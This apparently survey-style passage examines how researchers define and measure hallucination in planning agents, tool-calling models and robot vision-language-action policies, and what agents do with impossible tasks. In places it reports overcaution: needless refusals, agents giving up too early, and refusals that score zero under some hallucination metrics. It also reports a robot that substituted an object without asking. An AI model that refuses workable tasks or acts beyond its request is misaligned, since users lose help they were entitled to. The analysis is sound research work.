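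Under the progress test, the verdict depends on whether the goal includes keeping the rule. Suppose the goal is only a clean shirt, and the robot can reach it in one action by washing the shirt in the shower, which breaks the rule. If the robot obeys the rule and instead opens the cupboard and takes the soap, it is still one action from the goal after each step, because the shower is still the quickest route. Both steps therefore count as hallucinated, although they belong to a sensible plan, so leaving the rule out of the goal penalises a robot for obeying it. If the goal includes the rule, using the shower makes the goal unreachable, so that action counts as hallucinated, while opening the cupboard and taking the soap do not.

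### One action or the whole plan

Carrying the bucket away and back involves no impossible movement and no false claim. Zhang and colleagues treat redoing a completed step as unfaithful to the agent's history, so they might object to a second identical trip but not to the first. The trip fails under the flexible definition because it both lowers the return and adds steps that stray from the goal. Only the outward half fails the progress test, because bringing the bucket back reduces the remaining work.

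Under Soh and Lim's test for whole plans, the trip can also make the plan a hallucination, because each task has an action budget. The shortest permitted way to clean the shirt takes three actions: open the cupboard, take the soap and wash the shirt in the bucket. The trip adds two, so the plan succeeds with a budget of five actions but is a plan hallucination with a budget of four, even though every movement in it is possible.

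The needless refusal does no harm, but it includes a false statement. "Nothing can be done" is a claim about the room, and the bucket and soap show that it is wrong. Liu and colleagues' test therefore applies to the statement, and so does Zhang and colleagues', since the robot could see the bucket. If the robot said only that it was unsure how to continue, it would make no false claim about the room.

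The flexible definition doesn't count a refusal as a hallucination. A refusal achieves less than the best plan would, but a hallucinated plan must also be plausible, which Chakraborty and colleagues explain as seeming to attempt the goal, and a refusal attempts nothing. A robot that answered every request with "I'm not sure how to do that" could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero by the tests in the first three columns. Soh and Lim's test for whole plans would count every refusal as a hallucination.

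### Two invented agents

These differences can change an agent's published rate and its rank. The numbers in this comparison are invented for illustration. Two agents each write 100 plans for similar rooms, and each plan contains either no fault or exactly one of the six actions:

| Plans (illustrative) | No fault | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
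| Agent 2 | 70 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Agent 1 mostly forgets to open cupboards. Agent 2 rarely does, but it more often invents objects, breaks the house rule and gives up. Their hallucination rates are:

| Standard | Faults that count | Agent 1 (%) | Agent 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be carried out | A, B, D | 26 | 10 |
| Assumes something false (named objects and statements) | A, F | 5 | 13 |
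| Assumes something false (unmet preconditions as well) | A, B, D, F | 29 | 17 |
| Conflicts with the context | A, C, F | 6 | 22 |
| Any of the six faults | A to F | 40 | 30 |

The last row applies to the flexible definition if the developer treats refusals as plausible, and to the progress test if the goal includes the house rule.

Depending on the definition, Agent 1's hallucination rate on the same 100 plans ranges from 5 to 40 per cent. Agent 2 does better than Agent 1 under three of the five definitions and worse under the other two. Real models can also swap ranks, as some did when Chakraborty and colleagues compared two measures of invented objects in HEAL.

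The feasibility rates can also change while the plans stay the same. If someone turned the water back on, Agent 1's rate would fall from 26 to 20 per cent and Agent 2's from 10 to 8. If the water stayed off but the robot's "take" skill opened doors automatically, both rates would be 8 per cent. Neither change would affect the rates for conflict with the context.

Publishing a count for each fault would avoid much of this confusion. Readers could then add up the faults that matter for their own system, which a single rate doesn't let them do.

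### A trade-off between executable and correct plans

A change that reduces hallucinations by one standard can make plans worse by another. In an early example, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, 2022) asked language models to plan household tasks such as making breakfast. They gave each model one example task with its plan, then tested it on 88 other tasks in the VirtualHome simulator.

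Huang and colleagues measured executability and correctness separately. A plan was executable if the simulator could interpret every step and each step's preconditions held. For correctness, ten people read each plan and said whether its steps would complete the task. The researchers explain that a plan to wander around the house would be highly executable but mostly incorrect.

Plans in free text often failed because the simulator did not recognise their wording. A model might write "open TV" where the simulator required "switch on TV". Huang and colleagues therefore mapped each step onto one of the simulator's 47,522 permitted steps:

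1. The planning model wrote several possible phrasings of the next step.
2. A second language model measured how close each phrasing was in meaning to every permitted step.
3. The system chose the permitted step with the highest score, max over phrasings p of [similarity(p, step) + β · P(p)]. P(p) is the average log-probability that the planning model gave to the words of the phrasing, and β sets how much that counts.
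4. The chosen step replaced the original wording in the prompt, and the planning model continued from there.

The system stopped if no permitted step scored highly enough. It also replaced the fixed example with the plan for the most similar known task. The results for the two main models were:

| | Executable (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.79 | 77.86 |
| GPT-3, mapped to permitted steps | 73.05 | 66.13 |
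| Codex, free text | 18.07 | 64.87 |
| Codex, mapped to permitted steps | 78.57 | 54.88 |
| Plans written by people | 100.00 | 70.05 |

Mapping reduced the share of GPT-3's plans that failed the feasibility standard from about 92 to 27 per cent, but people judged fewer of the plans correct after mapping. Huang and colleagues found two main causes. The system badly handled compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and it sometimes stopped too early because the simulator had no action close enough to what the task needed.

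The gain in executability is far more certain than the loss in correctness. The two models' correctness figures have standard errors of about 5 to 8 points, so a drop of 10 or 12 points in either model could be due to chance. The simulator's limited set of actions also made it harder for people to write correct plans, since readers judged only 70 per cent of the human-written plans correct.

GPT-2, which is older and smaller, shows more clearly why executability is not enough. Its largest version wrote executable plans 39.40 per cent of the time, far more often than GPT-3 did in free text. But most of the executable plans from small models repeated the prompt's example, which was for a different task, so a plan may contain no impossible action and still ignore the request.

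### Restricting agents to real tools

These models are long out of date, but developers of software agents now use a stricter version of the same idea. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) defines tool hallucination as calling an unregistered tool or giving a real tool arguments that it doesn't accept. Developers can prevent invented names with constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every continuation that cannot lead to a permitted name while the model writes.

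Suppose a model gives 40 per cent probability to the right tool, 30 per cent to real but unsuitable tools and 30 per cent to invented names. If the program removed the invented names and scaled the rest up to total 100 per cent, the right tool would have 57 per cent and the unsuitable ones 43 per cent. The model would then call both the right tool and unsuitable ones more often.

This arithmetic helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, restricting the answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid outputs to valid ones. *Brief Is Better* (2026) reports that two small models restricted to real function names still chose the wrong one in 24.5 and 9.5 per cent of cases when they answered without reasoning first. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a restriction raised Qwen3-8B's share of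 well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points, but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models that already wrote only well-formed calls gained no accuracy.

A restriction can do more harm when the right answer is to call no tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that the restriction raised one model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5 to 78.1 per cent but, in a different test, lowered another model's reliability score from 83.6 to 60.9 per cent. The paper suggests that a list of tool names pushes a model towards naming a tool even when none is suitable.

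Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this directly. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, first freely and then restricted to the ten names or "None". They could therefore still decline. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Change with the restriction (percentage points) | Choosing the right tool | Declining when no tool fits |
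|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, English | +17.0 | −29.5 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, Korean | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, English | +11.2 | −26.5 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, Korean | +10.1 | −24.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, English | +59.6 | −8.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, Korean | +62.7 | +1.5 |

The restriction also made the models stop after one line, so not all of these changes came from the list of names. Lee measured the effect of stopping early separately. For the largest model in English, it accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained in choosing tools, but for none of the loss in declining. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score for declining by 20.0 points and the list of names raised it by 19.5, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

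The restriction also corrected 698 refusals that the scoring had marked wrong because the models stopped after one line without a list of names. In 545 of them, the original output had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the restriction makes answers readable without improving the model's judgement, and that it makes models more likely to name a tool than when they answer freely. In an analysis that Lee had not planned in advance, the amount of probability the restriction removed strongly predicted the harm when it was above about 48 per cent, but made no difference below that level.

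If only calls to unregistered names count as hallucinations, every restricted model has a hallucination rate of zero. Even a model that called a weather service to answer a legal question would score zero. Lee uses that example to show what can go wrong when a model always calls something. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends measuring well-formed calls, correct calls and correct refusals separately. Every model in these tests with a stated size has at most 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show how large the trade-off is in today's leading models.

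## Whether a robot's movements can show a false belief

A checker can look up the name in a wrong tool call, but when a vision-language-action model outputs only positions for an arm and a gripper, anyone who applies the false-belief view has to infer from the movements what the model took to be true. "Belief" here can mean just an internal state that represents some fact about the scene and that the movements depend on. A robot would falsely believe that it held the soap if such a state represented the soap as being in the gripper while the gripper was empty, and if that state caused the arm to move as it did.

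### Carrying an object that is not there

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose a criterion based on behaviour. A model shows "state hallucination" if it continues a task as though the robot had achieved something that it has not. They distinguish three kinds in pick-and-place tasks:

- **Grasp hallucination:** the gripper closes in free space without touching the target object.
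- **Transport hallucination:** after a failed grasp, the gripper stays closed and moves towards the destination without the object.
- **Place hallucination:** the gripper opens at the destination without holding the object.

A grasp does not count if it touches the object but fails because the aim was slightly off or the object slipped. If the arm then carries on to the destination anyway, that is a transport hallucination.

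In simulation, the labels come from the simulator's record of where the objects are and whether the robot is holding them. On a real robot, Lee and colleagues labelled what they could observe of the interaction. Neither method needs a correct trajectory for comparison or access to the model's internals.

They tested OpenVLA on simulated tabletop tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, and a newer model, π0.5, in simulated kitchens. The table gives results before and after a treatment that they call unlearning:

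| Share of runs (%) | OpenVLA, before | OpenVLA, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Grasp hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 22.9 |
| Transport hallucination | 38.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Place hallucination | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Task completed | 26.0 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 54.3 |

The three kinds differ in how strongly they suggest a false belief. An arm that moves an empty gripper to a basket and opens it certainly looks as though it is acting on a false belief, but a gripper that closes too early may only have been badly aimed. Almost all the hallucinated runs included a premature close, but in only 7.6 per cent of runs did π0.5 go on to move its empty gripper as if it held an object. Most of π0.5's hallucination rate therefore comes from premature closes, the more ambiguous kind.

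### Features that accompany the failures

Lee and colleagues also looked inside the models. In failed runs with hallucinations, the models paid less attention to the gripper and the target object, and more to the background, than in clean successes. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Theirs had 4,096 features, with 100 active at a time. They scored each feature, within each region of the image, by how closely it went with hallucination:

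score = m(HF) − ½ · [m(CS) + m(NF)]

Here m is the feature's peak activity during a run, averaged over all runs with a given outcome. HF stands for failures with a hallucination, CS for successes without one, and NF for failures without one. Without NF, a feature that accompanied failure in general would also score well. Some features stayed weak in clean successes and rose sharply around the moment of hallucination, across different tasks and scenes.

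For the unlearning, the researchers chose five combinations of feature and region linked to hallucination and five linked to success. They trained small additions to each model that weakened the first group and strengthened the second. Averaged over the simulations and 50 real-robot runs, the hallucination rate fell by 21.7 percentage points and task success rose by 22.1. The researchers also report that the models kept 89 per cent of their earlier good behaviour, which is the average of the share of completed tasks that stayed completed and the share of hallucination-free steps that stayed hallucination-free. A cruder method, which trained the models against the movements they had made in hallucinated failures, raised OpenVLA's hallucination rate to 84 per cent and left it unable to complete any task.

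These results show that the chosen features are useful for repair, but not what they represent. A feature that becomes active while the arm carries nothing might represent "object held", but it might equally represent "time to move to the basket". Lee and colleagues define state hallucination as a pattern of behaviour, yet a caption in the same paper describes the model as acting on a "false belief". Their features don't justify attributing a belief to the model, because the researchers selected them using labels that came from behaviour.

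### The same movement as a habit

The rival explanation is that the policy replays a habit and represents nothing false about the object. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao et al., 2026) suggests how this could happen after a failed grasp. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position is a good guide to the stage of the task, since a raised arm is nearly always carrying something. A policy may therefore learn to rely on the arm's position alone. After a missed grasp, the raised arm looks much as it does in a successful run, so the policy produces the next carrying movement. The demonstrations also contain few retries, so a policy might have no useful response even if it detected the failure.

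Training can leave habits of this kind almost unpenalized. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the instruction can be predicted from the scene. Formally, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v), where the left side is how much the action a and the instruction ℓ reveal about each other once the image v is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and using language does not help the model fit the data.

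Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. It completed 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 per cent of tasks in three of the four groups, close to the ordinary model's 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0. In the fourth group, where several tasks share the same scene, it completed 9.8 per cent, compared with the ordinary model's 97.4.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the same tasks to test whether high scores reflected understanding. The original test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. In one scene, when the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the usual spot and grasped at air. When a tin of soup stood there instead, the arm took the soup. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx" or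 random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the salad dressing.

Those cases are examples without failure rates, but the test of moved objects gives a clearer measure. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, an older relative of π0.5, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The success rate of π0.5 did not fall to zero until about 0.4 units.

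Zhou and colleagues call grasping at air a perceptual hallucination but also attribute it to memorised movements, and these explanations compete. If the policy would make the same movement whatever stood on the table, the movement does not show what the policy represents as being there. Lee and colleagues' criterion would still count the grasp at air as a hallucination. It is less clear whether it would count the grasp of the soup, since the gripper did not close in free space. Yet the arm may have followed the same habit both times, in which case any difference in label would come from the soup being in the gripper's path.

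The nonsense instructions do not show that robots ignore language in general. In *Encoded But Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions with unrelated sentences. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent in the LIBERO group with several tasks per scene, but only from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent in the group that includes the salad dressing.

### Returning to the old position

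A policy that reaches for an object's old location may have lost track of the object, or it may have located the object and reached for the old location anyway. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MIRAGE-Bench, tried to distinguish these cases. They tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

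In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object itself. π0.5 closed it at the training position in 121 of 200 runs and on the requested object in 42.

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 runs. The researchers call this a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training (197, 191 and 157 of 200 runs, respectively). This is an instruction shortcut, because the remembered place the robot goes to depends on the wording of the request.

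Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that π0.5 went to the original target in 86.5 per cent of trials, which looks like the scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues used only five combinations of scene and request, so the choice of combinations may explain why the two results differ.

To find out whether the models had located the moved object, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the object's name in the instruction attended to each part of the image. Attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in the four other models they measured. π0.5 therefore seemed to have located the object, even though it mostly went to the wrong place.

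They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. On the grounding route, the parts of the model that process the image read the instruction, and the parts that produce the movement read the image. On the direct route, the movement parts read the instruction themselves. For this test they used a stricter count, which left out reaches that a shortcut could explain. The results for π0.5 with moved objects were:

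| Route blocked | First closes on the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The correct location was therefore guiding some of the movements, while the direct route was sending the arm back to the old one. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead the arm to the same place when nothing has moved, so ordinary tests cannot reveal the conflict.

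This is good evidence against a simple false belief in π0.5. An observer who saw only the arm would infer that the model represented the object at its old position, but the model's internal activity followed the object to its new one. For π0, whose attention did not follow the object, the same inference may be right, or the model may have represented no position for the object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone does not show which of these cases applies.

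Jiang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for the identity of the target. When they asked for another visible object, all four models they tested in simulation still approached the old one in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. Yet simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object with high accuracy from the internal activity of fine-tuned models. A model can thus contain information that has little influence on what the arm does.

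### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for where in a model the instruction affects the movement. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and gave π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, instructions corrupted in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions such as "left", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then copied internal activity from the run with the correct instruction into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement. Where that was too slow, they estimated the effect from gradients.

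Reversed directions and missing instructions had large effects, but naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym for an object that was present. A written plan that names a missing object can be read as assuming that the object exists. It would be odd to read a robot's movement that way when it barely changes in response to such an instruction, and the weak response fits a habit better than a false belief.

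The gradient estimates agreed closely with the slower method for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09), so the layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are less reliable. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, which measures whether language influences the movement but not whether the model uses it correctly. They did not let the robot act on the corrupted instructions.

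### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A habit can produce a false belief, so the two need not be alternatives. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, which learn to predict what comes next in a record of actions and observations.

The simplest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that observes the expert opening box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. Suppose the model then has to choose with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there. Ortega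 and colleagues call this a delusion because the model wrongly uses its own action as evidence about the world.

Observing a bad result does not necessarily cure it. In another of their examples there are five levers, one of them better than the rest. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Two ways of updating its belief θ about which lever is best are:

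- **As if the expert had acted:** P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- **As its own action:** P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Here a is the pull and o is the result. The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself, and the second formula drops the factor P(a | θ) because the model's choice says nothing about the levers. In the first formula, lever 3 gains a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6 over any other lever because "the expert" pulled it, and loses a factor of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 because it paid nothing. The odds in its favour therefore double with every failure:

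| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Belief that it is best, own pulls counted as evidence (%) | Correct belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 67 | 1 |

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, a model of the first kind pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns and received five payouts, although lever 1 was the best. In all three of their runs with the correct update, the model ended up pulling mostly lever 1.

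A gripper could go wrong in the same way. Demonstrators move the arm to the basket only when it is holding something, so in the training data this movement is strong evidence of a successful grasp. A policy that treated its own movement as a demonstrator's would infer that it held the object. It could do this even without a record of its past actions if it receives the arm's position, which reflects what the arm has just done. The arm-position habit that Peng and colleagues describe could then work through a false belief.

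Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations are informative enough. A clear picture of an empty gripper should outweigh the evidence from the arm's own movement, provided the policy uses the picture. They also argue that recorded demonstrations alone generally cannot remove the problem, because the model needs to learn what the expert would have done after the model's own choices.

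### Interventions that could separate the two

An experiment has to change what the model represents and see whether the arm's movement changes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this in MolmoBot, a simulated robot model. When the researchers edited the internal activity that encoded the angle of the robot's wrist, the wrist turned the opposite way, as though the model were correcting an error in its position. When they edited activity tied to the gripper command, the gripper did what the edit specified. The paper calls the first kind of activity belief and the second action. A classifier could read both equally well, so being able to read the activity doesn't show whether it is belief or action.

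The same researchers found a signal in MolmoBot for contact with the target object, which a classifier read with 91.3 per cent accuracy. To check that the signal did not merely follow the usual timing of the task, they moved the object into the gripper early or took it away during a grasp, and the classifier still performed well above chance. MolmoBot tracked the stage of the task less robustly. Freezing the arm mid-reach raised the share of commands to close the gripper by 43 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the arm stops in the demonstrations when the gripper closes, so the model treats a pause as a cue to grasp. Some of what Lee and colleagues count as grasp hallucination could have this cause, in which case the model would be wrong about the stage of the task but not about contact.

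These methods suggest an experiment on failed grasps. A researcher would stop the simulation just after an empty gripper had set off for the basket, and restart it several times from the same point:

1. Read the contact signal. If it indicates "no contact" and the arm carries on regardless, the model has no false belief about contact.
2. If it indicates "contact", change it to "no contact". If the arm goes back for the object, the false signal was driving the movement. An edit of the same size to an unrelated signal should not have this effect.
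3. Leave the signal alone and change only the arm position reported to the model. If this makes the arm go back, position was the cue. The contact signal then shows whether the cue worked through a belief: on Ortega and colleagues' account it should change too, whereas in a plain habit it need not.

The second step works only with a policy that sometimes retries. If training never taught the policy to retry, the arm would carry on whether or not the edit corrected a false belief. None of the studies described here ran this whole experiment. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' work on moved objects, which blocked routes inside the model and observed the arm, but it concerned where an object was, not whether the robot held it.

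A different design could make the belief easier to find. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a policy with a separate internal state that tracks events such as contact, grasp and release. Researchers could look for the belief in that state, but they would still have to show that it affected the arm's movements.

### Stopping the arm

Whether a robot's movements show a false belief matters little to someone who only needs to stop an arm that is carrying nothing. Peng and colleagues detect this failure with a force sensor. Their system treats a grasp as failed if the robot is in the carrying stage, the command to grip is on and the measured force is below a threshold. It then hands control to a policy trained to retry. With suction grippers in simulation, the whole system raised task success from 69.2 to 87.6 per cent for one model and from 85.9 to 92.4 per cent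 for π0.5. On a real robot, the gains were 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points.

A force sensor cannot identify the tin of soup, however, because it registers only that the gripper is holding something. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) adds a separate model that compares the lifted object with a stored picture of the requested one. If they differ, the controller opens the gripper. The system also intervenes if the arm is about to release the object more than 8 centimetres from the destination. These checks require information about what the user asked for and what the gripper holds, but not about the policy's beliefs.

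The difference matters to someone who wants to repair the policy. π0 and π0.5 both tend to return to an object's old position, but blocking the direct route helped only π0.5. With the route blocked, π0 still closed its gripper at the old position in 198 of 200 runs, compared with 197 before, and never closed it on the moved object.

Zhang and colleagues also built a correction for π0.5 that strengthens the grounding route and suppresses the direct one while the model generates a movement. On ten tasks with moved objects, it raised the share of first closes on the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. For a milk carton, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 in 50 runs. The correction could only strengthen a location that the model already had, so it did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name had shown little preference for the right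 part of the image.

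## What the right action is when the task cannot be done

Most tasks have many acceptable plans, but an impossible task seems to have one right answer, which is to do nothing and say the task can't be done. HEAL assumes this when it removes everything a household task needs and treats producing no plan as correct. If this is right, impossible tasks have a reference answer, which ordinary planning tasks lack.

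### Stopping, asking, searching and substituting

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup and there is no cup in view. The robot could stop and report this, ask what the person meant, look elsewhere or offer a mug. Researchers disagree about which of these responses to accept.

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) count an agent as correct only if it ends the task and reports a failure. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who mapped household plans onto permitted steps.) They gave agents that operate screens impossible instructions, such as to click a red button when every button was blue. Clicking a blue button counted as wrong.

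Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (*Do What?*, 2025) reward a robot for suggesting a substitute when the requested object is missing. If someone tells the robot to close a safe and the scene contains only a jar, it should say that it sees no safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If the request is absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", it should refuse.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) accepts either a refusal or a clarifying question. One of its instructions is to move "the wooden block" in a scene with several. A question is the better reply there, because the task is possible once the robot knows which block to move. The paper counts searching as a failure, however, and 287 of GPT-5.4's failures were plans to look for the object and then act. Each test used a single still picture, but a robot in a real room could turn its camera to look for the object.

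They also marked down 137 plans that used another object to get round a ban on contact. One of their contradictory instructions is to hand over a red block without touching it. A person who only wanted to keep the robot's gripper off the block might accept the robot pushing it across with a stick.

There is therefore a reference answer again only after someone has decided what the agent may observe, what it may do and whether it can talk to the user. Substituting something else without asking is the riskiest of these replies. In a test in *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot model was told to lift an orange block that did not exist. It lifted a red one and put it in a cabinet, then failed the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

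### Looking before reporting that something is missing

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, made searching part of the task. Their agent moves between fixed viewpoints in a scanned building, following an instruction that names a room and an object. At each step it can move, stop and identify the object, or declare "not found". Half of the instructions name an object that is not in the room. People do make this mistake, and Su and colleagues cite a memory study in which participants misremembered an item's location about one time in seven.

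They made the false instructions by altering real ones:

1. A language model replaced the object with a plausible one that was not on the room's list. For a laundry room, "turn off the exhaust fan" became "sit on the stool".
2. An object detector searched every panoramic image of the room for the new object.
3. If the detector found it, the system tried another object. Otherwise it paired the false instruction with the original.

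People checked 5 per cent of the pairs and found fewer than 2 per cent of those wrong. The main test uses 718 pairs from buildings the agents had not seen in training.

A score based only on the final decision would reward lucky guesses from the doorway. Su and colleagues' main measure, REV-SPL, also takes account of the search. It is the average over all tasks of:

reached × decided × C × min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

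"Reached" is 1 if the agent entered the right room, and "decided" is 1 if its final answer was correct; each is 0 otherwise. C is the share of the room's listed objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search planned by a program. If the instruction mentions a landmark, such as a chair, the reference search covers the viewpoints from which the original object was visible. If not, it goes around the room and covers objects not yet seen.

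An agent that answers correctly after seeing 80 per cent of the objects, but searches twice as far as the reference, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that declares "not found" at the door scores zero. The formula is less suitable for tasks that can be done, because an agent that spots the object immediately loses marks for not looking at the rest of the room.

| (%) | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
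|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 5.6 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 6.1 |

Su and colleagues added a "not found" output to DUET, an existing navigation model. They report that this leads to premature abstention, in which the agent declares an object missing before it has searched properly. Many search paths are reasonable, and the training examples don't show when a search is complete, so a model that imitates them can learn to stop without learning what justifies stopping. Su and colleagues give no separate rate for premature declarations, but DUET saw fewer of the room's objects than their own system, ROAM, which uses one model to find the room and another to search it.

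Even ROAM decides poorly. DUET was right in 63 per cent of the tasks where it reached the room, and the two versions of ROAM were right in 64 and 66 per cent (the second column divided by the first). Always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. In 55.7 per cent of the cases where ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly declared an object missing, it had failed to reach the right room.

How much an agent should search before giving up depends on how often instructions are false. Suppose it has checked 80 per cent of the places where an object could be, would have recognised the object, and has not found it. If half of all instructions are false, as in VLN-NF, the chance that the object is absent is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent. If one in seven is false, the chance is (1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.2), or 45 per cent, so the object is probably in one of the unchecked places. An agent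 tuned to VLN-NF could therefore give up too early in a home where false instructions are rarer.

### Failing an impossible task without refusing it

Most vision-language-action models have no "not found" output, so an observer has to judge from the robot's movements whether it declined the task. Failure alone is poor evidence that it declined, because the robot may have tried anyway. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle that a robot was supposed to pick up, the arm grasped at air.

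Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, studied this difference with matched pairs of tasks. They took 40 simulated LIBERO tasks and rewrote the instructions so that no action could satisfy them, but left the scenes unchanged. The resulting 1,413 cases are of four kinds:

- The instruction contradicts itself.
- It names an object that is not there.
- It assumes a false spatial relation between objects.
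- It asks for something physically impossible.

Each run with an impossible instruction was paired with a run of the same model on the original, valid task from the same starting state. Both runs were checked for whether the robot completed the original task. The robot could complete it even when given the impossible instruction, by ignoring whatever made that instruction impossible.

| (%) | Original task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, impossible instruction | Approach to the original object in failed runs | Reduction in movement in failed runs |
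|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 68.7 | 37.0 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 74.1 | 17.8 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 68.8 | 13.3 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 20.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 19.9 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 32.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 58.6 | 19.2 |

The last two columns cover only pairs in which the model completed the valid task but not the impossible version. "Approach" is how much closer the gripper got to the original object, as a percentage of how much closer it got in the valid run. A robot that stayed still would score 0 for approach and 100 for reduction in movement.

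When OpenVLA failed, it still made 68.7 per cent of its usual approach on average, even though it looks the most cautious when judged by completed tasks alone. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence", meaning that the robot keeps pursuing the invalid goal and fails for some other reason. They add that failures varied widely and not all fit this description.

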